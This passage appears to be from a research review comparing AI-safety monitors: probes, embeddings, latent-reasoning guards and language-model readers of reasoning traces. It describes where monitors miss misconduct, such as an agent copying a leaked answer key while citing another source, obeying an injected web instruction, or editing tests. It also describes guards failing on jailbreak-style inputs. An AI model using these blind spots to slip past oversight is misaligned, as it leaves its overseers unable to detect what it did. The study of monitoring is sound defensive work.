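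Even with perfect labels, the method would show only that the model could have answered from memory. Yu and colleagues say that it cannot establish which source the model used for a particular answer. A model may still read a familiar document in the prompt, and an unfamiliar document may resemble something it remembers. A lack of difference in the hidden states also doesn't show that the model relied on the context. Yu and colleagues propose experiments that force a model to use one source, which would provide true labels for testing attribution methods.

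### Citations to compressed documents

Many systems shorten the retrieved documents before the model reads them, which saves computation but can make citations misleading. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, September 2026) scores each citation twice, once against the text the model saw (the emitted score) and once against the original documents (the grounded score). Precision is the share of citations that support their claim, according to a natural language inference classifier. The table gives results for 944 questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

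| Compression | Text kept | Emitted precision | Grounded precision | Unsupported claims, checked against text the model saw | Unsupported claims, checked against sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 44% | 44% |
| Selected sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 46% | 46% |
| Selected words | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 51% | 90% |
| Written summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 17% | 88% |

Citations to summaries looked much better than citations to full documents, although few led back to a source. When asked how many state parks Virginia has, the model answered 34 and cited document 1, which did give that number. But document 1 was a summary written by another model, with no link to any source, so a reader who follows the citation can't check whether the number is right.

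The 88% figure doesn't mean that 88% of the claims were false or absent from the sources. Summaries don't record where their content came from, so Mody searched the ten source passages most similar to each summary unit and accepted a passage only if the classifier rated that passage alone as supporting the unit. This search found a source for about 41% of the units and could miss paraphrases or facts spread over several passages. A second classifier showed a similar gap on 100 of the questions (0.78 against 0.13), but nobody has checked the scores against human judgments.

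Selecting whole sentences avoids the gap because each sentence keeps its link to the source. But it lowered the answers' score for containing the expected text from 0.34 to 0.26.

A monitor that uses attribution overlap would have the same problem with summaries. If the answer cites a summary and the summary determined the answer, the overlap is perfect, even if the summary contains an error found in none of the original documents. The monitor would have to trace both the citation and the influence back to those documents.

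### Unsupported claims and deliberate misconduct

Low overlap signals that a claim may be unsupported, because the documents the answer cites are not the ones that produced it. Unsupported claims are a serious risk in medicine or law, but none of these six studies tests whether overlap predicts deliberate misconduct. Their labels mark hallucinations, source sentences, likely training data or whether a citation supports a claim.

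A model can also cause serious harm when overlap is high. If a model answers a request for weapon instructions by copying from a retrieved manual and cites the manual, the overlap is one. The overlap is also one if an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page and names the page as its source.

The most promising use for safety is to look for documents that influenced an answer but aren't cited in it. If an agent finds a leaked answer key, copies from it and cites only a textbook, removing the key from the context should change the answer, while removing the textbook should not. This would give a monitor evidence of influence that is missing from the trace, but only if the agent couldn't have produced the same answer from the textbook or from memory.

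## Embedded rationales in place of written ones

A monitor can save computation by replacing written reasoning with vectors, and researchers have done this in two ways. One is to convert the watched model's reasoning trace into a vector, so the monitor doesn't have to process the trace word by word. The other is to have the monitor itself reason in vectors before it gives a verdict. This second kind of monitor still reads the whole exchange, so it saves only the time it would have taken to write out its own reasoning.

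### Turning a trace into one vector

To compute an embedding, a text encoder splits the passage into tokens, gives each token a starting vector, and passes these vectors through layers that update each one using information from the others. A pooling step then reduces them to a single vector, usually by averaging them or keeping one particular token's vector. Many encoders accept only about 512 tokens at a time, so a monitor has to split a long trace into pieces first.

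Training determines which passages get similar vectors. In contrastive training, the encoder receives pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. If $q$ is the embedding of one text, $p^+$ that of its partner and $p_j$ those of all the candidates, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p_j)/\tau}},$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. The loss falls as partners move closer together and other texts move away. Partners usually share a subject, so the encoder learns to preserve the topic, and it may give "I will delete the failing test" and "I will not delete the failing test" similar embeddings.

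Averaging can also hide a rare event. Suppose a trace has 400 sentences of equal length and only one reveals that the model copied a leaked answer. Suppose also that a classifier gives that sentence a score of 10, while its scores for ordinary sentences vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The revealing sentence raises the trace's average by 10/400, or 0.025. If sentence scores are independent, the averages of ordinary traces have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.05, so the rise is only half a standard deviation and the AUROC is about 0.64. In a trace of 40 sentences, the AUROC would be about 0.87.

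A monitor that embedded each sentence separately and kept the highest score would catch this case almost every time, because the telling sentence scores 10 and the highest of 400 ordinary scores is usually around 3. But it would have to compute 400 embeddings, and it wouldn't help much with a subtler sentence. If the telling sentence scored 3, the AUROC would be about 0.67 with the maximum and 0.54 with the average.

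Real encoders may do better than this calculation suggests, because the vectors of other tokens can pick up information from the sentence that reveals the misconduct. Misconduct mentioned throughout the trace also remains detectable after averaging. This is probably why averaged hidden states worked well in probes for harmful answers, where the dangerous subject usually appears throughout the trace.

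### Evidence on embedded text

Direct tests are scarce. None of the studies discussed here uses a ready-made encoder to embed a model's reasoning trace and then tests whether a monitor given the embedding detects misconduct as well as one that reads the full text.

Two experiments with small encoders come close to testing embedded rationales, because such encoders normally classify a text from one pooled vector. In Chan and colleagues' work, ModernBERT was far worse than the probe at predicting unsafe answers from traces. In Jiang and colleagues' work, CodeBERT detected attempts to cheat about as well as hidden-state monitors did. An attempt to cheat often leaves visible signs in the code, such as an edited test, whereas a trace about a harmful request can look much the same whether the model then refuses or complies. Both encoders learned from labelled examples of the task, so neither result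 shows how much of the relevant information a general-purpose embedding would keep.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with general-purpose embeddings, using users' queries rather than reasoning. The task was to predict whether a query needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. They used the same 1,600 labelled queries to train a classifier on embeddings from E5, a widely used encoder, and probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the prompt.

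They also wrote 220 misleading queries. One gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and then asks for that number. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

| Method | Ordinary queries: all three labels right | Misleading queries: targeted label right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 61.8% |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0% | 62.3% |
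| E5 embedding | 84.1% | 62.3% |
| Hidden-state probe | 94.0% | 79.1% |
| Llama, prompted with four examples | 68.0% | – |

On the misleading queries, the embedding did no better than counting sequences of words and characters. These queries are short, so averaging over a long text can't explain the result. The encoder seems to have kept the surface cues but lost the distinction that mattered, or at least made that distinction hard for a simple classifier to find.

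But E5 is a far smaller network than Llama, so the probe's lead may come as much from the larger model that processed the query as from using hidden states instead of embeddings. A larger encoder might do better. Choo and colleagues didn't test a language-model reader on the misleading queries. On the ordinary ones, the prompted Llama did worse than E5, but it had four labelled examples instead of 1,600.

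An older essay-marking experiment gives some idea of how well a written assessment can replace the original text. Chu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rationale Behind Essay Scores*, had a language model write comments on each essay, then trained smaller models to predict human markers' scores. Given only the comments, most of the smaller models kept over 80% of the agreement with human markers that they achieved when given the essay itself. One model, Pegasus, kept only 40% to 50%. The comments were based on marking guidelines that specified what to assess, whereas a monitor for unexpected misconduct has no such guidelines.

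### Guards that reason in vectors

Much more evidence exists on monitors that do their own reasoning in vectors. It comes from guards, models that label users' requests and a model's answers as harmful or harmless. GuardReasoner, a guard from 2025, uses almost 300 tokens per exchange to write a rationale before giving its labels. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) introduced CoLaGuard in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*. It learns from the same written rationales but doesn't write any when it is used.

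Training moves the reasoning from text into vectors in stages:

1. Llama 3.1 8B learns from 127,000 examples to write a rationale step by step and then the labels.
2. The researchers replace the written steps with latents one at a time, up to six.
3. About a fifth of the examples have more than six steps, so a last stage deletes whatever text is left and keeps the six latents.

The feedback works much as in COCONUT, but a model that has only ever received token embeddings as input may handle raw hidden states badly. CoLaGuard therefore mixes each hidden state $h_{t-1}$ with an average of token embeddings $e(v)$, weighted by the probability that the model gives each token at that point:

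$$\tilde{e}_t = \alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\sum_v p(v \mid h_{t-1})\, e(v).$$

If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 and "illegal" 0.3, the second term is 0.7 times the embedding of "harmful" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "illegal". During training, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.6. A version that used only the hidden states had an F1 score of 81.8, two points below the full method.

The table gives the average F1 for requests and answers over ten tests, with all times measured on the same type of GPU.

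| Guard with 8 billion parameters | F1 | Time per exchange | Tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (writes its reasoning) | 83.77 | 4,408 ms | 289 |
| CoLaGuard, six latents | 83.78 | 342 ms | 13 |
| CoLaGuard, latents removed | 80.92 | 236 ms | – |
| Llama Guard 3 (no reasoning) | 75.55 | 111 ms | 4 |

CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner's F1 and is about 13 times faster. It keeps most of its lead over Llama Guard 3 when its six latents are removed. The same trained model is still 5.4 points ahead without them, and they add another 2.9. The 2.9 may overstate the latents' contribution, because the model was trained to answer only after six latents.

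The comparison with Llama Guard 3 also favours CoLaGuard because CoLaGuard's training data includes examples from four of the benchmarks used for the tests. WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters and no reasoning step, averages 82.5 on the same tests. Compared with this stronger baseline, reasoning adds only about 1.3 points, whether or not the guard writes it out.

Training on rationales can help a classifier even if it writes none when deployed. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict from a single hidden state at the end of the input. During training, the same network also learned to write out another model's rationale. This improved average scores on seven general language tasks by between 0.7% and 5.5% over ordinary classifiers, without extra computation when deployed. The content of the rationales mattered, since an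 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 87.5 to 82.5 when the researchers paired examples with the wrong ones. Each result comes from a single training run, and the tasks were unrelated to safety.

### Translating the latents for an audit

CoLaGuard's latents don't let a person check why the guard raised an alarm, as a written rationale would. RealGuard (Liu, Li and colleagues, *REALGUARD*, 2026) adds a second model that writes an explanation on request. It starts from trained GuardReasoner models and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the answer is harmful. Training replaces the written rationales one judgment at a time, each with a single latent.

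In use, the guard produces a variable number of latents. After each one, it computes the probability that its reasoning is finished, and it stops when this exceeds 0.7 or after six latents. The largest version used 1.6 latents on average.

The second model, the audit decoder, has 1 billion parameters. It receives the text of the exchange and the guard's latents, and learns to reproduce a shortened version of the original rationale. Its training doesn't change the guard, so the guard's latents can't adapt to make the explanations sound better.

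With 8 billion parameters, RealGuard had an average F1 of 84.9 over the three judgments and took 57 ms per exchange, compared with 84.0 and 792 ms for GuardReasoner. (GuardReasoner's time is much lower than in the CoLaGuard study, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.) Training the same starting model on labels alone gave 83.0, and further training with written rationales gave 83.6. This supports the claim that the latents contribute something beyond extra training. But Qwen3Guard, which labels exchanges directly, reached 84.5 with 4 billion parameters and took 54 ms, so an operator may get nearly the same result without any reasoning.

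Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on 3,095 adversarial examples, which are worded to get a harmful request past a guard or a model's own refusal training. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Parameters | GuardReasoner | RealGuard | CoLaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 92.0 | 89.2 | – |
| 3 billion | 94.0 | 94.1 | – |
| 8 billion | 93.6 | 92.6 | 88.2 |

Writing out the reasoning gave better results at two of the three sizes, and CoLaGuard was more than five points behind GuardReasoner. A guard can therefore match another on ordinary tests and still be less robust. CoLaGuard's weakness came from one dataset, WildJailbreak, but CoLaGuard had the highest score of all seven guards on the adversarial part of WildGuard's test set. The examples were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who could query the guard and revise the prompt might find weaknesses that these scores don't measure.

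The audit decoder's explanations look good but are weak evidence of what the guard computed. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 87.7% of them acceptable for the largest guard, and human reviewers agreed with 94.8% of a sample of 386 judgments. When the decoder received only the latents, the acceptable share fell to 59.0%. When it received only the text of the exchange, with no access to the guard's reasoning, the share was still 83.8%, so adding the latents raised it by only about four percentage points.

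In one failure, a user asks whether the heart drug digoxin can be fatal, and the assistant wrongly answers that it can't. The guard labels the answer harmless, and the decoder's explanation is that the answer gives factual information. A reviewer who trusted the explanation would repeat the guard's mistake. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a useful explanation need not reflect the cause of a decision. A stronger test would replace the latents with those from a different exchange and check whether the explanation changes to match.

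### Written reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

F1 at a default threshold doesn't measure how well a guard performs when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning's Razor*, studied this by running the same models with and without written reasoning. As the risk score, they used the probability of "Unsafe" relative to "Safe", measured after the reasoning or immediately if there was none. They trained one of their guards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on GuardReasoner's data, which CoLaGuard and RealGuard were also trained on.

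| Llama 3 guard | Accuracy | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 80.6% | 13.8% |
| Without | 76.9% | 40.0% |

Reasoning made the guard more accurate overall, but at the strict threshold the guard caught only about a third as many harmful cases as it did without reasoning. The cause seems to be overconfidence. Many scores were moderate without reasoning, especially when the guard was wrong, but nearly all were close to 0 or 1 with it, including the mistakes. In one example, where a user asks for a short video script about making money with AI tools, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning moved from the request to scams that viewers might fall for.

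A guard can have high accuracy but low recall when few false positives are allowed. Suppose it scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful exchanges, and 80 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones score near 1. At the default threshold, its accuracy is 94% and its recall is 80%. A 1% false-positive rate allows only ten false alarms, so the operator has to raise the threshold until 40 of the 50 are gone. If the order of the 130 high scores is unrelated to which exchanges are harmful, this also removes about 64 of the 80 correct alarms, and recall falls to 16%.

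On average, the pattern held for both safety and hallucination detection, and for both reasoning and ordinary models, with some exceptions. On questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, because it rarely raised false alarms on this dataset. Reasoning also doesn't always improve accuracy. Before it was trained as a guard, the Llama 3 model was right 80.0% of the time without reasoning and 77.7% with it. Some of the recall figures are uncertain because the test sets are small. One has 446 answers, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows at most four, and a few confident mistakes can reduce recall to zero.

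Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked less well than using token probabilities. For QwQ-32B on the safety tests, recall at the 1% limit was 30.6% with token probabilities and no reasoning, but at most 15.5% with stated confidence. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped when it reasoned, but still worked less well than token probabilities.

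The most successful remedy was to average the scores from the two modes, with and without reasoning. For QwQ-32B on hallucinations, this gave 86.0% accuracy and 58.0% recall, compared with 85.8% and 39.2% with reasoning alone and 81.4% and 51.8% without reasoning. However, the model still has to generate the written reasoning. CoLaGuard could similarly average one run with latents and one without in less than 600 ms, but Sai and colleagues didn't try this.

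Neither of the two studies of latent guards reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The accuracy, recall and F1 that Liu and colleagues report for harmful requests suggest that the largest RealGuard flags about a tenth of harmless ones at its default threshold, ten times the limit that Chegini and colleagues used. Six latents might cause less overconfidence than 300 written tokens, or just as much. Sai and colleagues found that CoLaGuard's average latents for harmful and harmless exchanges start out similar and diverge with each step. This could mean that the guard gets better at separating the two groups, but written reasoning also pushed scores apart, and it moved the scores of many misclassified cases further toward the wrong answer. Tracking the latents for only the harmless exchanges that CoLaGuard mislabels would show whether they also move in the wrong direction.

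## Probes, word counts and language-model readers on nine tasks

The best monitoring method may depend on what the monitor has to predict. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (2026), Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared hidden states, simple text features and language-model readers on nine tasks. They looked for tasks on which reading the trace fails, because language models already do so well on existing monitoring benchmarks that other methods have little room to improve on them. An earlier five-task version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, calls those benchmarks saturated. The results can therefore show what works when a reader fails, but not how often readers fail in general.

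### Eight monitors

Four of the eight monitors use GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to read the trace. The model gets either a task description alone (zero-shot) or the description plus a handful of labelled examples (few-shot), and it gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 100.

For three of the monitors, the researchers trained probes on the watched model's hidden states: a linear probe, an attention probe and one that uses a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The third probe takes each feature's highest value over the trace, keeps the features that correlate most with the label, and applies logistic regression to them. As Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe might succeed by learning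 the task itself, whatever the hidden states contain.

The last monitor is a word-frequency classifier. It uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies the number of times a term appears in a trace by a weight that is larger for rarer terms. A common weight is $\ln(N/n)$, where $n$ of the $N$ traces contain the term. Suppose "wait" appears five times in a trace and occurs in 900 of 1,000 traces, while "snitch" appears once and occurs in only ten. The value is then 0.53 for "wait" and 4.6 for "snitch". Logistic regression then learns how strongly each term predicts one label. The classifier has no access to the model's internals and ignores most of the word order.

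### Labels from repeated sampling

A single continuation makes a poor label, because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. If a model would stop reasoning soon in 60% of continuations, a label based on one of them will be "no" 40% of the time. To label whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning, Ivanova and colleagues therefore generated 50 continuations from the same point. They counted a case as positive if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations, and as negative if it went on for more than 200 tokens in at least 45.

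They discarded everything in between. This makes the labels reliable but removes the cases with uncertain outcomes, which a deployed monitor would also have to score.

| Task | What the monitor predicts | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of reasoning | Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Maths puzzles | Trained on other subjects |
| Self-deletion | Will the next reply contain a shutdown command? | Maths and logic puzzles | Trained on other subjects |
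| Follow-up question | Will this trace raise or lower the confidence the model later states? | Ethical dilemmas | Maths puzzles |
| User's opinion | Did the user's view change the answer? | Moral anecdotes | Sarcasm detection |
| Professor's hint | Did an authority's view change the answer? | Mostly moral dilemmas | Everyday physics |
| Rare answer | Does the model seldom give this answer? | Mostly moral dilemmas | Everyday physics |
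| Relative length | Is the trace long or short for this prompt? | Maths puzzles | Chemistry |
| Answer entropy | How undecided is the model at this point? | Graduate-level science | Four other datasets |
| Compression | Which sentences should a summary keep? | Mixed questions | – |

For the first two tasks, the test set is always maths and logic puzzles, and only the training and tuning data change. The first seven tasks are scored with g-mean², on which random flagging gets at most 0.25. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on a validation set and kept it fixed for the tests.

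### Predicting what the model will do next

Qwen3-32B often checks a finished answer repeatedly. On one competition problem, it checked its answer 13 times without changing it. All three probes predicted the end of the reasoning with an AUROC above 0.90, even when their training data contained no maths. The language-model readers did worse than chance in that condition. On familiar data, the readers that gave a score reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.62.

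The readers failed because they nearly always predicted that the reasoning would end. Only half the cases were positive, but with yes-or-no verdicts the few-shot reader answered "yes" in every case and the zero-shot reader in 97%. This is partly due to how the researchers selected the cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked the places where Qwen stated a final answer, and every test case stops just before one, so almost all of them look nearly finished. Telling the two classes apart requires knowing when Qwen tends to check again, which a classifier can learn from 46,160 labelled examples but a reader can hardly infer from a handful.

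The test set has only 58 cases, so an AUROC of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The probes' lead is much larger than that.

In the self-deletion task, Gemma 3 27B received a puzzle and a note that it could type a command to shut itself down if it became frustrated. The user then rejected every answer, right or wrong. After 15 failed attempts at a question about the holes in a sliced bagel, Gemma wrote that it had an "unrecoverable flaw" and typed the command. A case was positive if Gemma typed the command in its next reply in at least 80% of 30 reruns. Gemma isn't a reasoning model, so the monitors used its ordinary replies.

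The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes had a clearly higher g-mean² than every text monitor, but AUROC was similar for the probes and the readers that gave scores. The difference came mainly from the thresholds. If a monitor gives every bad case a score of 0.8 and every good case 0.6, its AUROC is perfect, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything and its g-mean² is zero. The researchers had only 32 or 52 validation cases for choosing each threshold. A reader with a better threshold might have matched the probes.

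The follow-up task was much harder. Qwen answered an ethical question and then rated its confidence from 1 to 10. In one example, a student must decide whether to confess to a teacher about neglected homework. Two traces led to a confession, but the average confidence was 9.67 after one and 6.87 after the other. The researchers tested each trace by forcing it onto 15 new conversations and comparing the ratings with 100 ordinary ones.

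No monitor scored above 0.48 even on familiar data. On maths puzzles, the probes and the word count fell almost to zero, while the language-model readers lost less. The attention probe still had an AUROC of 0.6, so its threshold was again part of the problem. Qwen also can't access its earlier reasoning when it rates its confidence, so a monitor has to predict what answer the trace would produce and then how that answer would affect the rating.

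### Detecting what influenced an answer

For the task about a user's opinion, Qwen judged whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong. It answered 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times after the user had suggested a verdict. A trace counted as sycophantic if it ended in the suggested verdict and the suggestion had raised the share of answers giving that verdict by more than 30 percentage points. The comparison traces came from anecdotes where that share rose by less than 5 points.

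On familiar anecdotes, the linear probe scored 0.809 and the few-shot reader with yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.825. Both fell to about chance when the question was whether a comment was sarcastic. The word count's score fell the least, which suggests that some wording associated with sycophancy carries over between subjects. AUROC fell less than g-mean², so much of the drop came from thresholds that no longer fitted the new data.

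Some of the sycophantic labels are probably wrong. An anecdote could qualify if Qwen gave the suggested verdict in 14% of neutral runs and 45% of runs with the suggestion. Nearly a third of that anecdote's "sycophantic" traces might have reached the same verdict without the suggestion. The researchers adjust the detection rate for this, but doing so doesn't show which traces are mislabelled.

The other influence task replaces the user's opinion with a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours one option. This hint always points to the right answer when the question has one. In earlier versions the hint could be wrong, and monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct. This supports the suspicion that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probe was helped by hints that conflicted with the right answer.

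| Monitor | Familiar data | Everyday physics |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot reader | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word count | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The attention probe's lead on unfamiliar data comes from 1,196 traces but only 20 questions, so a few unusual questions could have changed the ranking. The familiar data are also hard to interpret, because Ivanova and colleagues describe them in one place as moral dilemmas and in another as a mixture of exam questions. Hints changed many answers on the medical and graduate-level science exams but almost none on two easier tests. If the familiar data included all of these exams, a word count could score well by detecting medical terms.

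### Comparing a trace with the model's other traces

In the rare-answer task, the monitor sees a single trace and must decide whether it leads to the common answer or the rare one. For example, Qwen says yes 77% of the time when asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting. Language-model readers beat the probes on familiar data, but the best score was only about 0.51, and most monitors were near chance on everyday physics. Ivanova and colleagues call the word count the most stable because it kept 98% of its score, but that score was at chance level both times, falling from 0.246 to 0.241.

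A trace may not contain the information this task requires. The prompt and the model's weights determine how common each answer is, so someone with both could find out by running the model 200 times. But the hidden states from a single run may not contain that result in a form a probe can use.

Language-model readers did better at judging whether a trace was long or short for its prompt. Two traces for the same problem about three-digit numbers reached the same answer in 685 and 2,903 words. A language model can estimate how much reasoning a problem needs and compare the trace with that estimate, which a word count can't do. The attention probe did about as well as the strong readers, perhaps by detecting how often the model checked its work.

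### Estimating indecision and choosing sentences

For the entropy task, the researchers forced Qwen to answer after each sentence of its trace and calculated the entropy of its probabilities for the answer options. The monitors had to predict this entropy from the trace so far. The researchers scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse than that.

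| Monitor | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions (median of four datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.42 | −0.88 |
| Zero-shot reader | 0.25 | −1.64 |
| Few-shot reader | 0.24 | −2.28 |

The word count reached an $R^2$ of 0.15 on familiar questions, and the other two probes were below zero. The monitors may still have learned something about indecision despite the large negative values. Average entropy was 0.45 on one unfamiliar dataset and 0.03 on another. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1 and every prediction is too high by 0.2, $R^2$ is −3, even though the predictions rank every case correctly. Ivanova and colleagues suspect this kind of scale problem, which a rank correlation would have tested directly.

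The compression task tests how much of a trace a summary can leave out. The summary always keeps the last five sentences and adds between 3 and 20 earlier ones. The researchers measure how much the model's probabilities change, both for the final answer and for the tokens of the next sentence. GPT-5.2 chose sentences by reading the trace, and another method chose those that received the most attention from the last sentence, but neither did particularly well.

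When a summary left out only one or two sentences, which ones it left out mattered about as much as going from almost none of the earlier reasoning to all of it. The most useful single sentence was often at the start, where the attention method rarely selected sentences. Any monitor that shortens a trace before scoring it, including by averaging it into one embedding, could therefore lose important information. However, the task measures what the model needs to reach the same answer, and the sentence that reveals misconduct could be a different one.

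### Three confounders

A monitor can score well by using something that happens to go with the label. Ivanova and colleagues discuss three such confounders.

Trace length is the simplest shortcut. The longer Qwen has been reasoning, the more likely it is to stop soon, so a monitor could do fairly well by counting tokens. The researchers balanced positive and negative test cases within each band of 500 tokens. For self-deletion, they matched cases by the number of replies and the length of the last one. They also balanced the classes within each prompt, so that recognising a difficult puzzle wouldn't help. A classifier could still learn to rely on length in training, but that wouldn't help it in the test.

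Uncertainty is a harder confound to remove. A suggestion is most likely to change an answer when the model was already undecided, and the sycophantic and comparison traces came from different anecdotes. A probe that appears to detect deference to the user may therefore be detecting how difficult the question was. A baseline that used only the entropy of the forced answers reached an AUROC of 0.83 on sycophancy, competitive with the best monitors.

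This is a useful signal for an operator who only wants to find answers that a user may have swayed, and it is the best result for uncertainty on anything close to misconduct. But the signal would also flag honest answers to difficult questions.

The third confounder arises when a task hides part of the trace. Suppose a monitor must infer what happened in the first half of a trace from the second half alone. The hidden states in the second half also reflect the first half, so a probe has indirect access to text that the reader never receives. The researchers advise against such tasks. Their own comparison may have a milder form of the problem, because the word count uses only the reasoning text, while hidden states also reflect the prompt.

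### When a word count beats a reader

The probes and the word count, which were trained on each task, beat the GPT-5.2 readers on six of the nine tasks. On unfamiliar data, each of them also did better than any reader on average across the seven main tasks. With only seven tasks, a different choice of tasks could easily have changed these averages.

The word count is the most informative control because it uses only the text. When it beats a language model that reads the same trace, as it did at predicting the end of the reasoning, the words must have contained evidence that the language model missed. A probe's success on the same task therefore does not prove that hidden states contain something the text lacks. Training is the more likely cause, since the probes and the word count learned from up to tens of thousands of labelled examples. Zollicoffer and colleagues' simple wording features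 also held up better than more elaborate detectors when the researchers removed endpoint cues.

The professor's hint gives better evidence for using hidden states, because the attention probe's score held steady on new questions while the scores of the word count and the language-model reader fell. But the eight monitors don't include a language model fine-tuned on the same labels, which would be the natural comparison.

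Ivanova and colleagues don't claim that probes are better monitors than language models. They tested only one reader, at medium reasoning effort and with a few versions of each prompt, and stronger readers such as GPT-5.6-Luna are now available. They also acknowledge that most of the tasks are unlike real deployments, largely because readers already do well on realistic tasks.

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, apparently a later version of the study, tested language-model readers with optimised prompts. They and the human reviewers still often did no better than chance, which makes a poor choice of prompt a less likely explanation for the readers' poor results. An AI agent with tools for examining the model's internals was best on some tasks, but no method was best overall. A combination of all the methods, selected on familiar data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven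 tasks, although they would be easy to beat if they were often guessing.

### Predicting a safety classifier's mistakes

A word count did much worse than a probe in an August 2026 study of guards (safety classifiers) that label exchanges without a reasoning trace. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) trained probes on a guard's hidden states to predict when its verdict conflicts with the policy of the company using it. The system reverses a verdict if the estimated probability that it is correct falls below 0.5.

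The name refers to using one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Using separate probes instead of a single one increased agreement with the policy by 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points.

The table shows the share of missed unsafe items that the probes caught, compared with probes that received only the classifier's confidence score.

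| Classifier and dataset | Hidden states | Confidence score | Harmless items blocked, before and after correction with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.3% | 22.4% | 4.9%, 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 38.3% | 5.9% | 12.0%, 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 80.6% | 69.9% | 1.8%, 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 34.6% | 9.9% | 4.1%, 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 29.1% | 3.1% | 3.8%, 2.6% |
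| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 54.6% | 44.5% | 0.5%, 2.8% |

A word-count model trained on the same labels caught between 6.6% and 55.8% of harmful items, at least 21.6 points fewer than the hidden-state probe in every row. It used the same text that the classifier read, so the probe's advantage must come from the classifier's layers making the information easier to use. Some of the gap might also come from the threshold, because the researchers used 0.5 for every input and didn't match the methods on how many harmless items they blocked.

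A probe that beats a word count may still not beat a language model that reads the full text. The labels came from GPT-5-Nano, a small language model that read each exchange and applied the written policy. A monitor that ran GPT-5-Nano with the same instructions would agree with these labels almost by definition, so the probe imitates a full-text reader using less compute. Correction improved results against human labels in four of the six combinations and worsened them in the other two. WildGuard's agreement with people on WildGuardMix fell from 98.7% to 95.7%.

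Sandoval and Topcu also tested what happens when the data change after deployment, a problem that caused many of the failures in Ivanova and colleagues' tests. They gradually added a category of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on, and raised an alarm when the probes' estimates suggested that errors were increasing. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached about 11.5% of traffic, but also in 14 of 90 runs with no change. A simpler monitor that tracked only the classifier's confidence scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at 13.4% of traffic, and raised no false alarms.

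After an alarm, the system retrained the probes on newly labelled examples. In 79 of the 100 runs, retraining kept both recall and the share of harmless items blocked within five percentage points of their original levels, using a median of 600 labels. But recall improved in only 44 of those 79 runs, so the old probes may still have been good enough in many of the other 35.

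## Compact signals as a first filter in deployed monitoring

An operator can run two monitors in a cascade. The first, often a probe, uses little compute and scores every exchange. The second uses more compute and reads the full trace, but only for exchanges that score above a threshold. Serious misuse and misconduct are rare, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

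### A million exchanges with 100 bad ones

Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are bad, and a probe flags 80% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Suppose also that a monitor that reads the full chain of thought flags 90% of the bad exchanges and 1% of the good ones. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| System | Bad exchanges caught | False alarms | Exchanges the reader processes |
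|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 80 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Reader alone | 90 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade | 72 | 100 | 10,079 |

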